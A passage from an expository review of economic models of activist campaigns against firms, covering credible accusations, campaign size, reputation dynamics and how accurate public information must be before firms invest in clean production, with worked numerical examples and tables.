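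Buyers also have to know how much harm the activist sees in the clean product. A group opposed to all logging might count a harm of 8 for every ream of paper, no matter how carefully the supplier chose the trees. It would pay up to 2 to condemn either a clean firm or a damaging one, so the believable range would shrink to a single point where it was indifferent between lying and staying quiet. The most committed groups can thus be the least informative, if they object to everything the industry does. Heijnen rules out such groups by assuming that the activist sees at least as large a proportional gap between the two products as buyers do.

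The model does not guarantee that campaigns persuade buyers. It also has an equilibrium in which buyers treat any advertisement as uninformative, the activist never advertises, and buyers rely on their prior beliefs about the company's conduct.

### Why the activist attacks bad firms

Heijnen's activist never pays to praise a clean product. Buyers buy the most when they believe a product is clean, so praise could only raise sales, and each clean unit still does some harm. The activist therefore stays silent. Buyers take its silence as good news, and the firm benefits without paying for praise.

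Real groups do praise products. The Dutch *Viswijzer*, a fish guide that the World Wildlife Fund promoted on television, tells shoppers which species to avoid and which to buy instead. Greenpeace advertised a refrigerator free of CFCs, gases that destroy the ozone layer, which a small German company had first produced. Heijnen's model cannot account for this praise because it has only one firm, so buyers have no better product to switch to. An activist has reason to praise a product when its sales replace those of a worse one, as in the 100-buyer example.

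### Why the activist may prefer not to know

Learning the truth can leave the activist worse off, because silence reassures buyers. Suppose everyone knows that the activist has not investigated, and the product is equally likely to be clean or damaging. Buyers expect damage of 3, and a third of them buy. The harm is 2/3 if the product is clean and 8/3 if it is damaging, an average of 1.67.

Now suppose everyone knows that the activist has investigated. If the product is damaging, the activist spends 0.5 and the harm falls to 2, for a total of 2.5, slightly better than 2.67. If the product is clean, the activist says nothing, buyers correctly infer that it is clean, half of them buy, and the harm rises from 0.67 to 1. The average is 1.75, so the activist would have been better off not investigating.

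The firm and its buyers gain on average in the same case. At a price of 10 and a unit cost of 9, the firm earns 0.33 when nobody knows whether its product is clean or damaging. With an informed activist, it earns 0.5 if the product is clean and 0.25 if it is damaging, an average of 0.375. Buyers' gains from trade are always half the firm's profit. Good news adds more sales than bad news removes, so average sales rise, which the activist does not want.

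Heijnen shows that knowledge can help the activist only if *gL*/*gH* is below *dL*/(*dL* + *dH*) and the product is likely enough to be clean. In the example, the ratio is 0.25 and the limit is 0.33, so the activist gains if the chance that the product is clean is above two thirds. A high chance helps because buyers are then complacent, and a damaging product they don't suspect does a lot of harm.

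Investigating is worth something to an activist only if it minds the damage more than buyers do. If it minded the damage only as much as they do, *gH* would be 4 instead of 8, and the harm would be 1 whether half of the people bought a clean product or a quarter bought a damaging one. Informing buyers would then not change the average harm, and the campaign would still cost money.

Research on advisers in general supports the same conclusion. *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (Pei 2015) extends Crawford and Sobel's model so that the sender has to acquire its information before it speaks. The sender has no reason to go to the trouble of gathering details that it would then keep to itself. Distrust therefore reduces both what an interested party finds out and what it can communicate.

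The result depends heavily on how buyers interpret the activist's silence. Van der Made assumes instead that people who hear nothing from the activist do not know it investigated, so they do not change their minds. A clean finding then does not increase sales, and learning the truth cannot hurt the activist. This assumption seems closer to how most shoppers behave, since few know which companies a campaign group has investigated and cleared.

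### When the clean product costs more to make

Heijnen also considers the case where a clean product costs more per unit to make. Buyers can then learn whether a product is clean either from the firm's high price or from the activist's advertising against damaging products. The activist would rather the firm distort its price, while the firm would rather the activist advertise.

An activist can inform buyers at a lower total cost to buyers, firm and activist than the firm can by signaling through its price, but only if the product is probably clean. The activist bears a cost only when the product is damaging, whereas the firm bears one whenever the product is clean.

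### When the firm chooses and the activist decides whether to look

So far, whether the product is clean has been a matter of chance. In the final version of the model, the firm chooses whether to make it clean. The clean technology adds a fixed cost *K* but does not raise the cost per unit. The activist decides whether to pay *F* to investigate, and buyers can see whether it did.

There is always an equilibrium in which the firm is damaging. If everyone expects the firm to be damaging, buyers would learn nothing new from an investigation, so the activist does not pay for one, and without one the firm has no reason to become clean.

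If *K* and *F* are small, there are also two equilibria in mixed strategies. The activist investigates just often enough to leave the firm indifferent. When it does investigate, a clean firm sells to half of the people and a damaging one to a quarter, which is worth 0.25 in profit. If *K* is 0.05, the activist has to investigate one time in five. The firm in turn is clean just often enough to make an investigation worth exactly *F* to the activist. In the example this happens at two different probabilities:

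| Cost of investigating (*F*) | Lower probability that the firm is clean | Higher probability that the firm is clean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 70% | 98% |
| 0.02 | 73% | 95% |
| 0.03 | 78% | 91% |
| 0.04 | None | None |

The lower figure is a tipping point. With *F* at 0.02, if people expect slightly more than a 73% chance of clean production, an investigation is worth more than it costs, so the activist always investigates and the firm has good reason to be clean. If they expect slightly less, the activist stops investigating and the firm stops producing cleanly. Departures from the higher figure correct themselves. If the chance of clean production rose above 95%, the activist would find too little to justify investigating, and the firm would profit from cheating again.

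Both the firm and the activist do better at the higher figure, and that figure approaches certainty as investigations get cheaper. Campaigns are then rare. If the firm is clean 95% of the time and the activist investigates one time in five, buyers see a campaign 1% of the time. In the working paper, Heijnen credits the long-run benefit of the activist's presence "solely" to its threat to advertise. The number of published exposés would therefore be a poor measure of what a group achieves, since a successful group may have few to publish.

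But the conditions are demanding. In the example, the activist will pay at most about 0.036 to investigate, less than 3% of the harm and spending it expects. If investigating costs more, only the bad equilibrium remains.

### Making lies expensive instead

Most of the difficulty comes from the 0.5 that the activist must spend to be believed. Even an honest activist has to spend it, and gets only credibility in return. Heijnen suggests that a group could reduce this cost by building a reputation for honesty.

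If buyers in the example simply took the activist at its word, it would gain from investigating at any odds, and the most it would pay to investigate would rise from 0.036 to about 0.17. With *F* at 0.02, the higher probability of clean production would rise from 95% to 98%. The tipping point would fall from 73% to 4%, so a trusted activist could start to improve a market even if buyers expected almost every product to be damaging.

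For buyers to believe an activist who wants them to buy less, a false accusation must bring the activist a loss that a true one does not. Crawford and Sobel assume that lying carries no penalty, while another branch of theory assumes that people can withhold facts but cannot lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* covers the cases in between, where someone may check and punish false claims, or people may dislike lying. In Heijnen's example, any expected loss of 0.5 or more that fell only on false accusers would keep the activist honest, so the activist would never incur it.

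Buyers cannot impose such a loss, but the accused firm can, because it has purchasing records, lawyers and a strong motive to expose a false charge. A group that names a company, a supplier and dates takes a greater risk than one that condemns an industry in general terms, so buyers have more reason to believe it. But a firm has no reason to dispute false praise of itself, so a rival or another activist has to catch it.

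## What happens when informing buyers costs money, and does society gain?

In Heijnen's model, the activist spends money to make buyers believe it, and once it has spent the right amount, its message reaches every buyer. For real groups, reaching people is often the expensive part. In van der Made's model, buyers believe whatever the activist tells them, but the activist pays more the more of them it reaches. It therefore has to decide how large a campaign is worth running, and the firm has to guess that size before it responds to the activist's demands.

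### How big a campaign, and when the firm gives in

One firm sells one product, and each buyer wants at most one unit. A buyer would pay 1 for a unit known to be clean and 1 − *θ* for one known to be damaging. Buyers' distaste *θ* is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Buyers think the product is damaging with probability *ψ*, which is below one half. The firm and the activist know whether it is.

The existing technology costs the firm nothing per unit. If it is damaging, the firm can replace it with a clean one that costs *c* per unit, and only the firm knows *c*. The activist suffers a loss of *α* for every damaging unit sold, and only the activist knows *α*. Informing a share *γ* of buyers costs the activist *kγ*²/2, so reaching a second tenth of buyers costs three times as much as reaching the first. The activist first asks the firm to change. If the firm refuses, the activist runs its campaign,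 and then the firm sets its price.

Let *ψ* be 0.2. With no activist, the firm charges 0.8, the most that the buyer with the strongest distaste will pay for a product with a one-in-five chance of being damaging. Everybody buys, so the firm earns 0.8. During a campaign, an informed buyer still buys only if *θ* is at most 0.2, so four out of five informed buyers stop buying. Sales fall to 1 − 0.8*γ*, or in general to 1 − (1 − *ψ*)*γ*.

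Informing slightly more buyers saves the activist *α*(1 − *ψ*) in harm and costs it *kγ* in effort. The two balance at

*γ* = (*α*/*k*)(1 − *ψ*).

A firm that refuses therefore earns 1 − *ψ* − (*α*/*k*)(1 − *ψ*)³. A firm that goes clean can charge everybody 1 and earns 1 − *c*. It goes clean if

*c* ≤ *ψ* + (*α*/*k*)(1 − *ψ*)³.

The first term is the extra price the firm can charge once buyers stop worrying, and the second is the profit that the campaign would have destroyed. Without an activist, only the first term remains, so van der Made considers only firms whose *c* is at least *ψ*.

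The table compares a moderately concerned activist with a very concerned one. In the last row, *c* is assumed to be equally likely to take any value between 0.2 and 1.

| | *α*/*k* = 0.5 | *α*/*k* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers informed if the firm refuses | 40% | 80% |
| Buyers who still buy | 68% | 36% |
| Firm's profit after the campaign | 0.544 | 0.288 |
| Highest *c* at which the firm goes clean | 0.456 | 0.712 |
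| Chance that the firm goes clean | 32% | 64% |

Here the group's influence over the firm depends on *α* and *k* only through their ratio, so halving the cost of reaching people increases that influence as much as doubling how much the group cares.

The firm also has less to lose if its industry already has a bad name, because buyers' suspicion has already lowered its price. With *ψ* at 0.4 and *α*/*k* at 1, the firm charges only 0.6 before the campaign. Fewer informed buyers walk away at that price, so the activist informs 60% of the public instead of 80%, and the campaign costs the firm 0.216 of profit instead of 0.512.

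These results depend heavily on the assumption that everybody knows once the firm goes clean, even though buyers could not observe its conduct before. Perhaps the activist announces the change and buyers trust it. But Staples had trouble establishing which forests its own paper came from, and a firm can promise to change without doing so. If going clean stopped the campaign but left buyers as doubtful as before, the firm could still charge only 0.8. The two thresholds would drop by 0.2, to 0.256 and 0.512, and the chances of conversion would fall from 32% and 64% to 7% and 39%. A good part of the activist's leverage therefore comes from its ability to vouch for the firm afterwards.

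### Why some buyers never hear

The activist stops short of informing the whole public partly because of the cost and partly because the firm would respond by cutting its price. Suppose *ψ* = 0.2 and the activist has informed 86% of buyers. At a price of 0.8, the firm sells to only 31% of the public and earns 0.25. It could earn the same by cutting its price to 0.5 and selling to half of the public. The lower price would reveal that the product is harmful, since no firm with a harmless product would charge so little, but the firm would lose little by revealing this because few buyers are still uninformed.

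This is bad for the activist, because if it informs a few more people than that, sales rise from 31% to 50% and the harm rises with them. An activist that cares only about harm would stop informing people just before the firm gave up pretending, even if leaflets were free. The general limit is (¾ − *ψ*)/(1 − *ψ*)². Van der Made assumes that the activist never cares enough to reach this limit, so the formula for *γ* holds throughout.

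*Informing the uninformed, sensitizing the informed* (Brécard and Chiroleu-Assouline, 2025) distinguishes campaigns that tell people about a product's harm from campaigns that make informed people care more. It treats not buying at all as the greenest behaviour. It also warns that a market in which everyone is informed and some people care intensely is not necessarily the greenest. The best mix of campaigns depends on the organiser's budget and on how much each kind achieves for its cost.

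### Paying for a report before asking for anything

The firm in the example would like to know which activist it faces. If *c* is 0.6, it should give in to the very concerned one and ignore the other. Every activist would therefore like to seem very concerned, and can claim to be without spending anything.

Van der Made's activist solves the problem by spending money where the firm can see it before making its request. It might hand the chief executive a visibly expensive report, arrive with highly paid experts, or commit in its annual report to years of work on the issue. Unlike Heijnen's buyers, the firm already knows that the accusation is true, so it learns from the spending only how hard the activist will fight.

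The spending works because a refusal hurts a very concerned activist more. When *k* = 1, the moderate activist has *α* = 0.5 and the very concerned one has *α* = 1. If the firm refuses, the moderate activist loses 0.42 (0.34 in remaining harm and 0.08 in campaign costs), and the very concerned one loses 0.68. If the firm believes an activist is very concerned, the chance of a refusal falls from 68% to 36%. That reduction is worth about 0.134 (0.32 × 0.42) to the moderate activist and about 0.218 (0.32 × 0.68) to the very concerned one.

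A report that costs 0.134 is therefore just expensive enough that the moderate activist gains nothing by imitating it. Any amount from 0.134 to 0.218 could serve as the signal, but van der Made argues that only the cheapest is reasonable. A firm that sees an activist spend 0.15 should already conclude that a moderate one would never spend that much, so the activist has no reason to spend more.

The contents of the report play no part in this. Van der Made suggests that the long investigations before the Staples campaign and Greenpeace's campaign against hazardous chemicals in clothing were arguably spending of this kind. They may have been, but a group that plans to accuse a company in public also has reason to investigate at length to get its facts right, so we cannot tell the motive from the length of a report alone.

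### When the firm refuses anyway

Suppose *c* is 0.8. The firm reads the expensive report and correctly concludes that a refusal will bring a campaign that reaches 80% of its buyers. It would earn 0.288 by refusing and 0.2 by going clean, so it refuses.

The activist has already spent 0.134 and now spends another 0.32. Its threat to campaign is credible because the campaign cuts the harm from 1 to 0.36, which is worth the cost even though the firm will not change its conduct. The firm loses almost two thirds of its profit, and 36% of the public still buys the damaging product. Van der Made calls this an impasse. With *c* spread evenly up to 1, an impasse follows 36% of the expensive reports. Impasses become rarer if the activist cares more, if campaigns are cheaper, or if clean technology is likely to be cheap.

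In the example, going clean would cost the firm only 0.088 more than enduring the campaign, while its refusal costs the activist 0.68 on top of the cost of the report. Both would gain if the activist could pay the firm 0.1 to change. The model doesn't allow such a payment, and real groups would hesitate to make one, since other firms would learn that being dirty can be profitable. The two sides could also compromise by having the firm clean up part of its production, but the model leaves this out.

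*Safe Bets, Long Shots, and Toss-Ups* includes such settlements and predicts that the two sides are more likely to negotiate when they are evenly matched and a fight would be expensive for both. Contests in which one side has a clear advantage and spends little are more likely to go ahead, especially when activists value the warm glow of campaigning or a win they can credit to their campaign. If so, long, ruinous impasses should be uncommon, but van der Made says they occur repeatedly and feature prominently in case studies. Both could be true, since people write case studies about the fights that did not settle.

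Van der Made predicts that firms will give in more often when the activist has invested more in preparation. If a firm holds out against a heavily prepared activist, a very large campaign should follow, while lightly prepared activists should mostly run moderate-sized campaigns. These predictions could be tested, but Van der Made offers no data.

### Why activists go for the easy cases

An activist with money for only a few campaigns does better to approach firms that can change cheaply. The very concerned activist loses 1 by doing nothing. If it approaches a firm whose *c* lies anywhere between 0.2 and 1, its expected loss falls to 0.38, including the cost of the report. If the firm's *c* lies between 0.2 and 0.6, the expected loss is only 0.15, because such a firm always gives in to the expensive report. Van der Made shows more generally that, at a given level of suspicion among buyers,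 a firm is a more attractive target if its costs are probably lower or if its conduct bothers the activist more.

Activists can therefore be expected to start with the companies for which change costs least and then move on to the rest of the industry, so the cost of the changes they win should rise over time. A group's early record would then be a poor guide to its later prospects. If nine of the first ten companies agreed to its demands, those were probably the nine for which agreeing cost least.

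### Who gains and who loses

Van der Made adds up the gains of buyers and the firm. The next table does this for a firm with damaging technology, still with *ψ* at 0.2. A buyer who pays 0.8 for a product that is really worth 0.5 to him counts as losing 0.3, even if he never finds out.

| | Buyers | Firm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No activist | −0.300 | 0.800 | 0.500 |
| Firm refuses, 40% of buyers informed | −0.172 | 0.544 | 0.372 |
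| Firm refuses, 80% of buyers informed | −0.044 | 0.288 | 0.244 |
| Firm goes clean | 0 | 1 − *c* | 1 − *c* |

Buyers as a group do better in every row below the first, and the firm does worse. But buyers who hardly mind the damage, with *θ* below 0.2, were paying 0.8 for a product worth more than that to them, and they lose this surplus if the firm goes clean and charges 1.

Surprisingly, a campaign against a firm that refuses always lowers the total. For example, if the buyer with *θ* = 0.5 buys in ignorance, he loses 0.3 and the firm gains 0.8, a combined gain of 0.5. If the activist warns him, he doesn't buy, and neither he nor the firm gains anything. In the 100-buyer example, an exposed firm's customers went to its rival, but this firm has no rival, so its customers go without.

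The total rises only when a firm goes clean and its *c* is below 0.5, but the very concerned activist pushes firms with costs of up to 0.712 to go clean. If *c* is spread evenly between 0.2 and 1, the average total falls from 0.5 to 0.468 with the moderate activist and to 0.436 with the very concerned one. If *c* is spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.4, either activist always succeeds, and the average total rises to 0.7.

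The condition for a gain is fairly mild in this example, although Van der Made describes it as a strong requirement. When *c* is spread evenly between 0.2 and an upper limit, the total rises with either activist as long as the limit is below 0.8. Since activists prefer to approach firms with low costs, the campaigns that take place should be better for society than a random selection.

The sum leaves out what the activist spends. With *c* spread between 0.2 and 1 and *k* at 1, the moderate activist spends 0.054 on average and the very concerned one 0.25, mostly on reports. When the firm's costs are certain to be below 0.456, the firm gives in to both activists, so neither needs a report or a campaign.

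Before the firm chooses its technology, a government agency that wanted to maximise the same total would sometimes like to threaten it with exposure. But once the firm has refused, exposure only destroys trades, so the agency would not follow through, and a firm that knows this ignores the threat. Van der Made concludes that the agency might want to leave the job to an activist, who cares only about the damage and will carry out the threat.

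Forced disclosure is an alternative that needs no threat, though the law would have to be enforceable. If every firm had to reveal its technology, a damaging firm would earn 0.25 and would go clean whenever *c* was at most 0.75. Van der Made argues that the agency would not want this either. That is true in the example when *c* is spread evenly up to 1, because the total would be 0.478, less than 0.5. With *c* between 0.2 and 0.4, the total would be 0.7, the same as with the activist.

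### Counting harm to everyone else

*θ* measures how a buyer feels about buying a damaging product, not the damage itself. The total therefore leaves out the people downstream of the factory, whom the activist exists to protect.

In a short extension, Van der Made has the agency also count a harm *h* for each damaging unit sold, and notes that informing buyers becomes worthwhile if *h* is large enough. In the example, the trades that a campaign prevents are worth 0.4 each on average to the buyer and the firm together, so informing buyers after a refusal raises the total once *h* is above 0.4.

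A much smaller harm is enough to justify the threat. With *c* spread evenly up to 1, the activist's presence raises the total if *h* is above about 0.06 for the moderate activist or 0.07 for the very concerned one, which is small for a product worth at most 1 to anybody. If the activist's spending counts too, these thresholds rise to 0.16 and 0.36. The activists put the harm at 0.5 and 1, so either could be overstating it by a factor of two and still do good on balance. The finding that activism usually lowers welfare is thus correct for the sum that van der Made computes, but it would not hold if third parties suffered even modest harm.

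### Keeping a firm's reputation in need of repair

The game so far ends after one campaign, but companies and activists usually meet again, and damage to a company's reputation lasts. Abito, Besanko and Diermeier (2014), in *Private Politics and Public Interest*, study a firm and an activist over three periods. In their model, the public can see the harm, and a firm's reputation is the public's general attitude to it. The model therefore describes what happens after a credence attribute has become public.

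The firm chooses how much to spend on reducing the harm, and spending more makes good news more likely. The activist chooses how hard to campaign, and campaigning harder makes bad news more likely. Good news raises the firm's reputation by one step and bad news lowers it by one, so the two cancel if they arrive together. A better reputation brings higher profits, but each step up adds less than the one before.

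Suppose, with invented numbers, that a step up in reputation would add 10 to the firm's profit per period, the step after that would add only 5, and a step down would cost 20. A chance *p* of good news costs the firm 50*p*², and future profits count as much as present ones. In the second period only one more period of profit is at stake, so the best *p* is the value of a step divided by 100. A firm at its starting reputation chooses 10%, one that has moved up chooses 5%, and one that has moved down chooses 20%. The firm in Abito and colleagues' model likewise makes less effort when its reputation is good.

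The activist in the model is pragmatic. It wants as much effort from the firm as possible and takes no pleasure in harming it. It campaigns in the first period to keep the firm, in the paper's word, "hungry". Suppose the campaign has a 50% chance of producing bad news. Without the campaign, the firm would choose a 20% chance of good news. With it, the firm raises that chance to 29%, because good news might also cancel a fall in its reputation that would make it lose about 39 over the next two periods. If its reputation still drops, the firm works harder in the second period too, so average effort in that period rises from 9% to about 13%.

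These results depend on reputation having diminishing returns. If each gain in reputation were worth the same to a firm, it would work equally hard whatever people thought of it, and the campaign would waste the activist's money. If each gain were worth more than the last, the activist would do better to help the firm improve its reputation. Abito and colleagues also predict harder campaigns against firms that are expected to do little on their own. Consistent with this, they cite a 2009 study by Lenox and Eesley, which found that environmental activists tended to target companies with higher greenhouse gas emissions.

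The two models differ on firms with poor reputations. In Van der Made's model, a firm that buyers already distrust has little to lose, so it resists. Abito and colleagues find instead that a firm works hardest when its reputation is poor. The study summarised in E4S's *Reimagining managerial practices* found that companies with average environmental records improved after activists criticised them in the media, while the worst and the best hardly reacted. The summary suggests that no investment might be enough to rescue the worst companies' reputations, and that the best may have little left to gain.

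That pattern fits a variant that Abito and colleagues mention in passing, in which gains in reputation benefit a firm little until its reputation passes some threshold, then a lot, then little again. A pragmatic activist would leave the firms with the worst reputations alone, since damaging those reputations further would only make the firms try less. The evidence concerns environmental performance, though, and a company's reputation can differ from its record.

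### When the pressure is worth its price

Abito and colleagues use a broader measure of social gain than van der Made does. It includes the benefit to outsiders of reducing the harm, as well as the firm's profits, its customers' gains and the cost of the campaign. Activism still lowers this total in many cases, because the activist deliberately damages the firm's reputation, and the measure treats that damage as a real loss to the firm and usually to its customers.

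A campaign raises total welfare only if each unit of effort by the firm does enough good. When the good is very small, the firm already makes more effort than is worthwhile to protect its image, and the activist pushes it to do even more. Campaigns are most likely to help when the harm is serious, reducing it costs little, and the firm cares a great deal about its reputation. The paper's candidate for such a campaign is the pressure on retailers such as Walmart over baby bottles made with bisphenol A, a plastics additive. Its candidate for a campaign that doesn't serve the public is one against animal testing, which it classes as a low-stakes harm. Readers who give weight to animal suffering will judge that campaign beneficial under the same model.

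Wages raise a similar difficulty. Abito and colleagues cite a study by Harrison and Scorse of Indonesian factories that supplied Nike, Adidas and Reebok, where wages rose 30% compared with domestic manufacturers in the same sector, with no detectable job losses. Abito and colleagues count a dollar that moves from shareholders to workers as leaving total welfare unchanged, while the campaign and the paperwork reduce it, so they conclude that the campaigns "probably reduced social welfare". They add that a dollar may matter more to a garment worker than to a shareholder, in which case the same campaign could be a gain. Whether society gains depends far more on how much extra weight a worker's dollar gets than on anything in the model of reputation.

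An activist who values the cause more than society does can still benefit society. When the harm is serious and the firm is worried about its reputation, some extra zeal moves the firm's effort closer to what is best for society, but beyond a certain point the damage to the firm outweighs the extra good. If there were several activists, each would leave some of the work to the others, so the total pressure on the firm would be lower. Society would be worse off if the campaigns do good, and better off otherwise.

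Abito, Besanko and Diermeier (2016), in *Corporate Reputational Dynamics, Private Regulation, and Activist Pressure*, let the game run forever and give the activist two tactics. Criticism gradually erodes a firm's reputation, while confrontation can set off a crisis that severely damages it. More patient or passionate activists are more likely to use confrontation, and the likeliest targets are patient firms whose brands depend on good citizenship. Confrontation carries a risk for the activist, noted in the 2014 paper, because a collapse in reputation can leave a firm with so little to gain from good conduct that it tries less than before.

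### A whole industry under watch

In Van der Made's model, the firm cannot leave the market and no new firm can enter it. *Watchdogs of the Invisible Hand* (Aldashev, Limardi and Verdier, 2015) allows both entry and exit in its model of an industry that campaign groups monitor. Firms enter if they expect a profit, their markups depend on how much competition they face, and each chooses whether to act responsibly. The paper uses the model to explain patterns in developing countries' industries under activist pressure, including why stronger pressure drives some firms out and why industries respond to it differently.

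The working paper by Aldashev, Limardi and Verdier (2013) describes two states in which the same industry can settle in the long run. One has fewer firms, a large share of which act responsibly, and the other has more firms, a smaller share of which do. This recalls the tipping points in the 100-buyer example, but here the number of firms differs as well as their conduct. Market size and consumer tastes, in turn, affect how much activism there is.

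Monitoring is harder to judge when it causes firms to leave the industry. Suppose an industry has 100 firms, of which 20 are responsible, and pressure drives out 50 of the others. The responsible share doubles to 40%, although no firm has changed how it produces. If buyers stop buying what the departed firms made, the harm falls. If the remaining irresponsible firms take over those sales, the harm may not fall at all, and buyers could face higher markups because fewer firms compete. The closures also affect third parties such as the departed firms' workers, whom a count of responsible firms leaves out.

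## How accurate must outside information be before firms invest?

Buyers usually learn about a company from newspaper stories, advertisements, campaign reports and company statements rather than from one well-informed activist. These sources often contradict one another, and buyers sometimes form the wrong impression. Calveras and Ganuza (2014), in *Building a reputation as a socially responsible firm*, ask how reliable that impression has to be before a firm pays for conduct its customers cannot see.

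In the model, many ordinary firms sell a damaging product at cost, and one firm can stand out by going clean. Buyers don't know what kind of firm it is. With probability *s* it is strategic, meaning it can go clean for a fixed cost *F* and does so only if that is profitable. Otherwise it is equally likely to be always clean, because clean production costs it nothing extra, or always damaging, because the change would cost too much.

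After the firm chooses its technology, all buyers receive the same news about the firm. If the firm is clean, the news is always good. If the firm is damaging, the news is bad with probability *a*, the accuracy of the information, and good otherwise. Bad news therefore proves that the firm is damaging, while good news only raises the probability that it is clean.

Let Π be the profit of a firm that buyers know to be clean. Suppose 100 buyers would pay between 0 and 4 extra for a clean product, with every amount equally common. The firm does best by charging 2 extra, which 50 of them will pay, so Π is 100. If buyers think there is a 60% chance that the firm is clean, each will pay 60% as much extra. The firm then charges 1.20 extra, keeps the same 50 customers and earns 60. Its profit is always Π times the probability that buyers assign to its being clean.

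### The two conditions

Consider an example with 200 firms, where *s* = 0.5, Π = 100 and *F* = 40. Of these firms, 100 decide strategically, 50 are always clean and 50 are always damaging. Accuracy is 50%.

Suppose buyers expect the strategic firms to invest. Then 150 firms are clean, and 25 of the 50 damaging ones escape exposure. Of the 175 firms with good news, 150 are clean, or 85.7%, so good news is worth 85.7 to a firm. A strategic firm that invests earns 85.7 − 40 = 45.7. If it cheats, it gets good news half the time and earns 42.9 on average, so it invests, as buyers expected.

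Suppose instead that buyers expect the strategic firms not to invest. Only 50 firms are clean, and 75 of the 150 damaging ones escape exposure, so good news is worth 40. A firm that stays damaging earns 20 on average, while one that invests earns 40 but spends all of it on the clean technology. The strategic firms therefore don't invest, and the buyers' expectation is again correct.

The general conditions follow in the same way. A firm that cheats saves *F* but loses the value of good news with probability *a*. If buyers expect investment, Bayes' rule puts the chance that a firm with good news is clean at (1 + *s*)/(2 − *a*(1 − *s*)). Investing is therefore stable if

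*a*(1 + *s*)Π/(2 − *a*(1 − *s*)) ≥ *F*.

If buyers expect no investment, the chance is (1 − *s*)/(2 − *a*(1 + *s*)), and not investing is stable if

*a*(1 − *s*)Π/(2 − *a*(1 + *s*)) ≤ *F*.

The left-hand side of each condition is what going clean adds to a firm's expected profit, before the cost of 40:

| Accuracy | Added profit if buyers expect investment | Added profit if buyers expect none | What a strategic firm does |
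|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 | 5.9 | Never invests |
| 50% | 42.9 | 20.0 | Either, depending on what buyers expect |
| 90% | 87.1 | 69.2 | Always invests |

More accurate information gives firms more reason to invest, because it makes cheats more likely to be caught and makes good news more valuable, since fewer damaging firms have any. With these numbers, investing becomes stable at 47% accuracy, and not investing stops being stable at 73%. Between those limits there is a tipping point, as in the 100-buyer example. At 50% accuracy, strategic firms have a reason to invest only if buyers think the chance that such a firm invests is above 83%. At 60% accuracy, a 39% chance is enough.

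Information can be less accurate and still lead firms to invest when more firms are always clean. If nearly every firm decides strategically and buyers expect none of them to invest, then almost no firm with good news is clean, and a lone investor gets no credit. This outcome, in which no strategic firm invests, can persist until accuracy reaches 93% if 90% of firms decide strategically, but only up to 60% if 10% do. A few firms that produce cleanly on principle, or because it is cheap for them, make it easier for buyers to believe that others have invested.

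When buyers care more, the information can be less accurate and firms will still invest. Raising Π from 100 to 150 lowers the two limits to 33% and 59%. Anything that reduces the reward has the opposite effect, and lowering Π to 60 raises the limits to 73% and 89%. This may be why Calveras and Ganuza (2015), in *The role of public information in corporate social responsibility*, find that stronger competition requires more transparency to sustain the same number of responsible firms.

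As evidence, Calveras and Ganuza cite a 2002 study by Dyck and Zingales, which found that companies respond more to environmental concerns in countries where more people read newspapers. The finding fits the model, but those countries may differ in other ways that also push companies to be cleaner.

### When the firm adds to the noise

Some of the information comes from the firm itself. Suppose ten reports circulate about a damaging firm and eight are critical. If buyers' overall impression matches a report drawn at random, accuracy is 80%. If the firm then places ten flattering reports of its own, only eight of the twenty are critical, and accuracy falls to 40%.

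Only a damaging firm has any use for this, since a clean one already gets good news. Calveras and Ganuza assume the firm can do it secretly and for free, so every damaging firm does it. Buyers know this and trust good news less. If they still expected strategic firms to invest, good news would be worth 83.3 instead of 93.8. Investing would then earn 43.3, but cheating would earn 60% of 83.3, or 50. The strategic firms therefore cheat, buyers stop expecting them to invest, and the value of good news drops to 35.7.

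| Kind of firm | Expected profit without the publicity (accuracy 80%) | Expected profit with it (accuracy 40%) |
|---|---|---|
| Always clean | 93.8 | 35.7 |
| Strategic | 53.8 | 21.4 |
| Always damaging | 18.8 | 21.4 |

The strategic firm loses 32.4 by having the option of publicity, even though the publicity is free to produce. Once it has chosen the damaging technology, flattering stories raise its profit whatever buyers believe, so it cannot credibly promise not to use them. Only the firm that would never have chosen the clean technology gains, and its gain is small. Firms can also dilute information in less obvious ways, such as improving only what outsiders measure.

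### Binding oneself through a partner

A strategic firm would therefore like to commit itself to not manipulating information, and Calveras and Ganuza suggest that it can do so through a non-governmental organisation (NGO) that buyers trust. In an extended version of the model, the firm first decides publicly whether to give up manipulation, then chooses its technology.

Suppose no firm has a partner, so that accuracy is 40% and an always-damaging firm earns 21.4. If that firm took a partner, accuracy would return to 80%. Even if buyers then believed it was clean, it would get good news only one time in five and earn 20, so it has no reason to sign with a partner. A strategic firm could sign, go clean and earn up to 60 instead of 21.4. Buyers who see a firm sign should therefore conclude that it is clean, and firms that are clean or willing to become so will sign.

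But then a firm without a partner looks damaging and earns nothing, so the always-damaging firms sign as well. Every firm then has a partner, so having one doesn't show which firms are clean. The partnerships help because they stop firms from obscuring bad news, which restores the 80% accuracy and the strategic firm's profit of 53.8.

If a partnership instead cost between 20 and 60, a damaging firm would lose money by signing but a strategic firm that went clean would not, so a signature alone would identify a clean firm. The strategic firm would keep at most 40, though, so it would prefer a free partnership.

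Calveras and Ganuza's real examples include Starbucks's partnership with Conservation International and the fruit company Chiquita's with the Rainforest Alliance. The clothing company Gap had two groups, Social Accountability International and Verité, evaluate its factory inspections. They also cite Yaziji, who advised managers in 2004 that advertising a partnership can bring stricter scrutiny from the press and regulators, which in the model amounts to higher accuracy. The examples show that such partnerships exist but not why the companies wanted them, and Calveras and Ganuza acknowledge that firms have other motives, such as gaining an NGO's expertise.

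The law can also limit manipulation. For instance, a 1999 European directive requires dealers to display the fuel consumption and carbon dioxide emissions of new cars. Stricter rules of this kind reduce what a firm gains from binding itself, so Calveras and Ganuza expect regulation to replace some partnerships.

### What false accusations do

In Calveras and Ganuza's model, nobody accuses a clean firm. This extension, which is not in their paper, drops that assumption. Let *b* be the probability that a clean firm gets bad news. Bad news then no longer proves that a firm is dirty, so buyers still pay something to a firm that receives it. Going clean now raises the chance of good news by only *a* − *b*, and good news is worth only the difference between what buyers pay after good news and after bad. A firm invests if *a* − *b* times that difference is at least *F*.

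At 50% accuracy the good outcome was only just stable, since investing added 42.9 to profit and cost 40. If 1% of clean firms get bad news, the added profit falls to 39.2 and the outcome is no longer stable. The table shows the accuracy needed to offset such mistakes, still with *s* = 0.5, Π = 100 and *F* = 40.

| Clean firms that get bad news | Accuracy at which investing becomes stable | Accuracy at which not investing stops being stable |
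|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 73% |
| 10% | 74% | 81% |
| 20% | 91% | 87% |

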